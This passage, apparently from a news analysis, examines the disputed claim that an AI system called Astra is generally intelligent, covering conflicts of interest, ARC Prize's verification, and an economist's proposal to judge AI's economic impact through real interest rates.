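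The claim that Astra was generally intelligent does no better in the audit. Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February, and OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. Aguilera Briones accepts that an interested party can still be right, but then someone independent has to check. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft had once provided for a panel of experts to verify AGI, but the companies had dropped that clause in April. ARC Prize independently checked Astra's scores but refused to conclude that it was AGI. Marcus also has an interest because he has publicly bet against success, though only $2,000 for charity is at stake.

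### Facts and words

Some of these disagreements are about facts, and Astra's results on every test anyone could think of would settle them. Walsh would know whether he had been wrong. Marcus would know whether Astra could follow a film, and whether the skill it showed in ARC's games held up in messier settings, which he called the key question. Most of these factual disagreements would take weeks to settle rather than years.

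Agüera y Arcas and Bach would go on disagreeing, because Agüera y Arcas thinks breadth is enough, while Bach wants a machine that learns from far less text. Both already know roughly how much text a language model is trained on. Aguilera Briones expects disputes like this to continue even once the evidence is in, because "intelligent" is partly a term of praise and people differ over what deserves it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has dismissed AGI as an "irrelevant marketing term", although he also said that it was "sort of" here.

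Halperin suggests using interest rates to argue about AI's economic consequences without relying on the term "general intelligence". If investors expected AI to make the economy grow much faster, real interest rates (rates after inflation) should rise, by his rule of thumb about one percentage point for each extra point of growth. Annual growth of 10% would mean real rates near 10%. Rates have risen since 2021, but Astra's release added little, and he cites a study by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi in which long-term Treasury yields fell on average by more than a tenth of a point around major model releases. Investors may be wrong about AI, and a very intelligent machine might do little for growth if firms were slow to use it, but neither OpenAI nor Nvidia can set the standard for this test.
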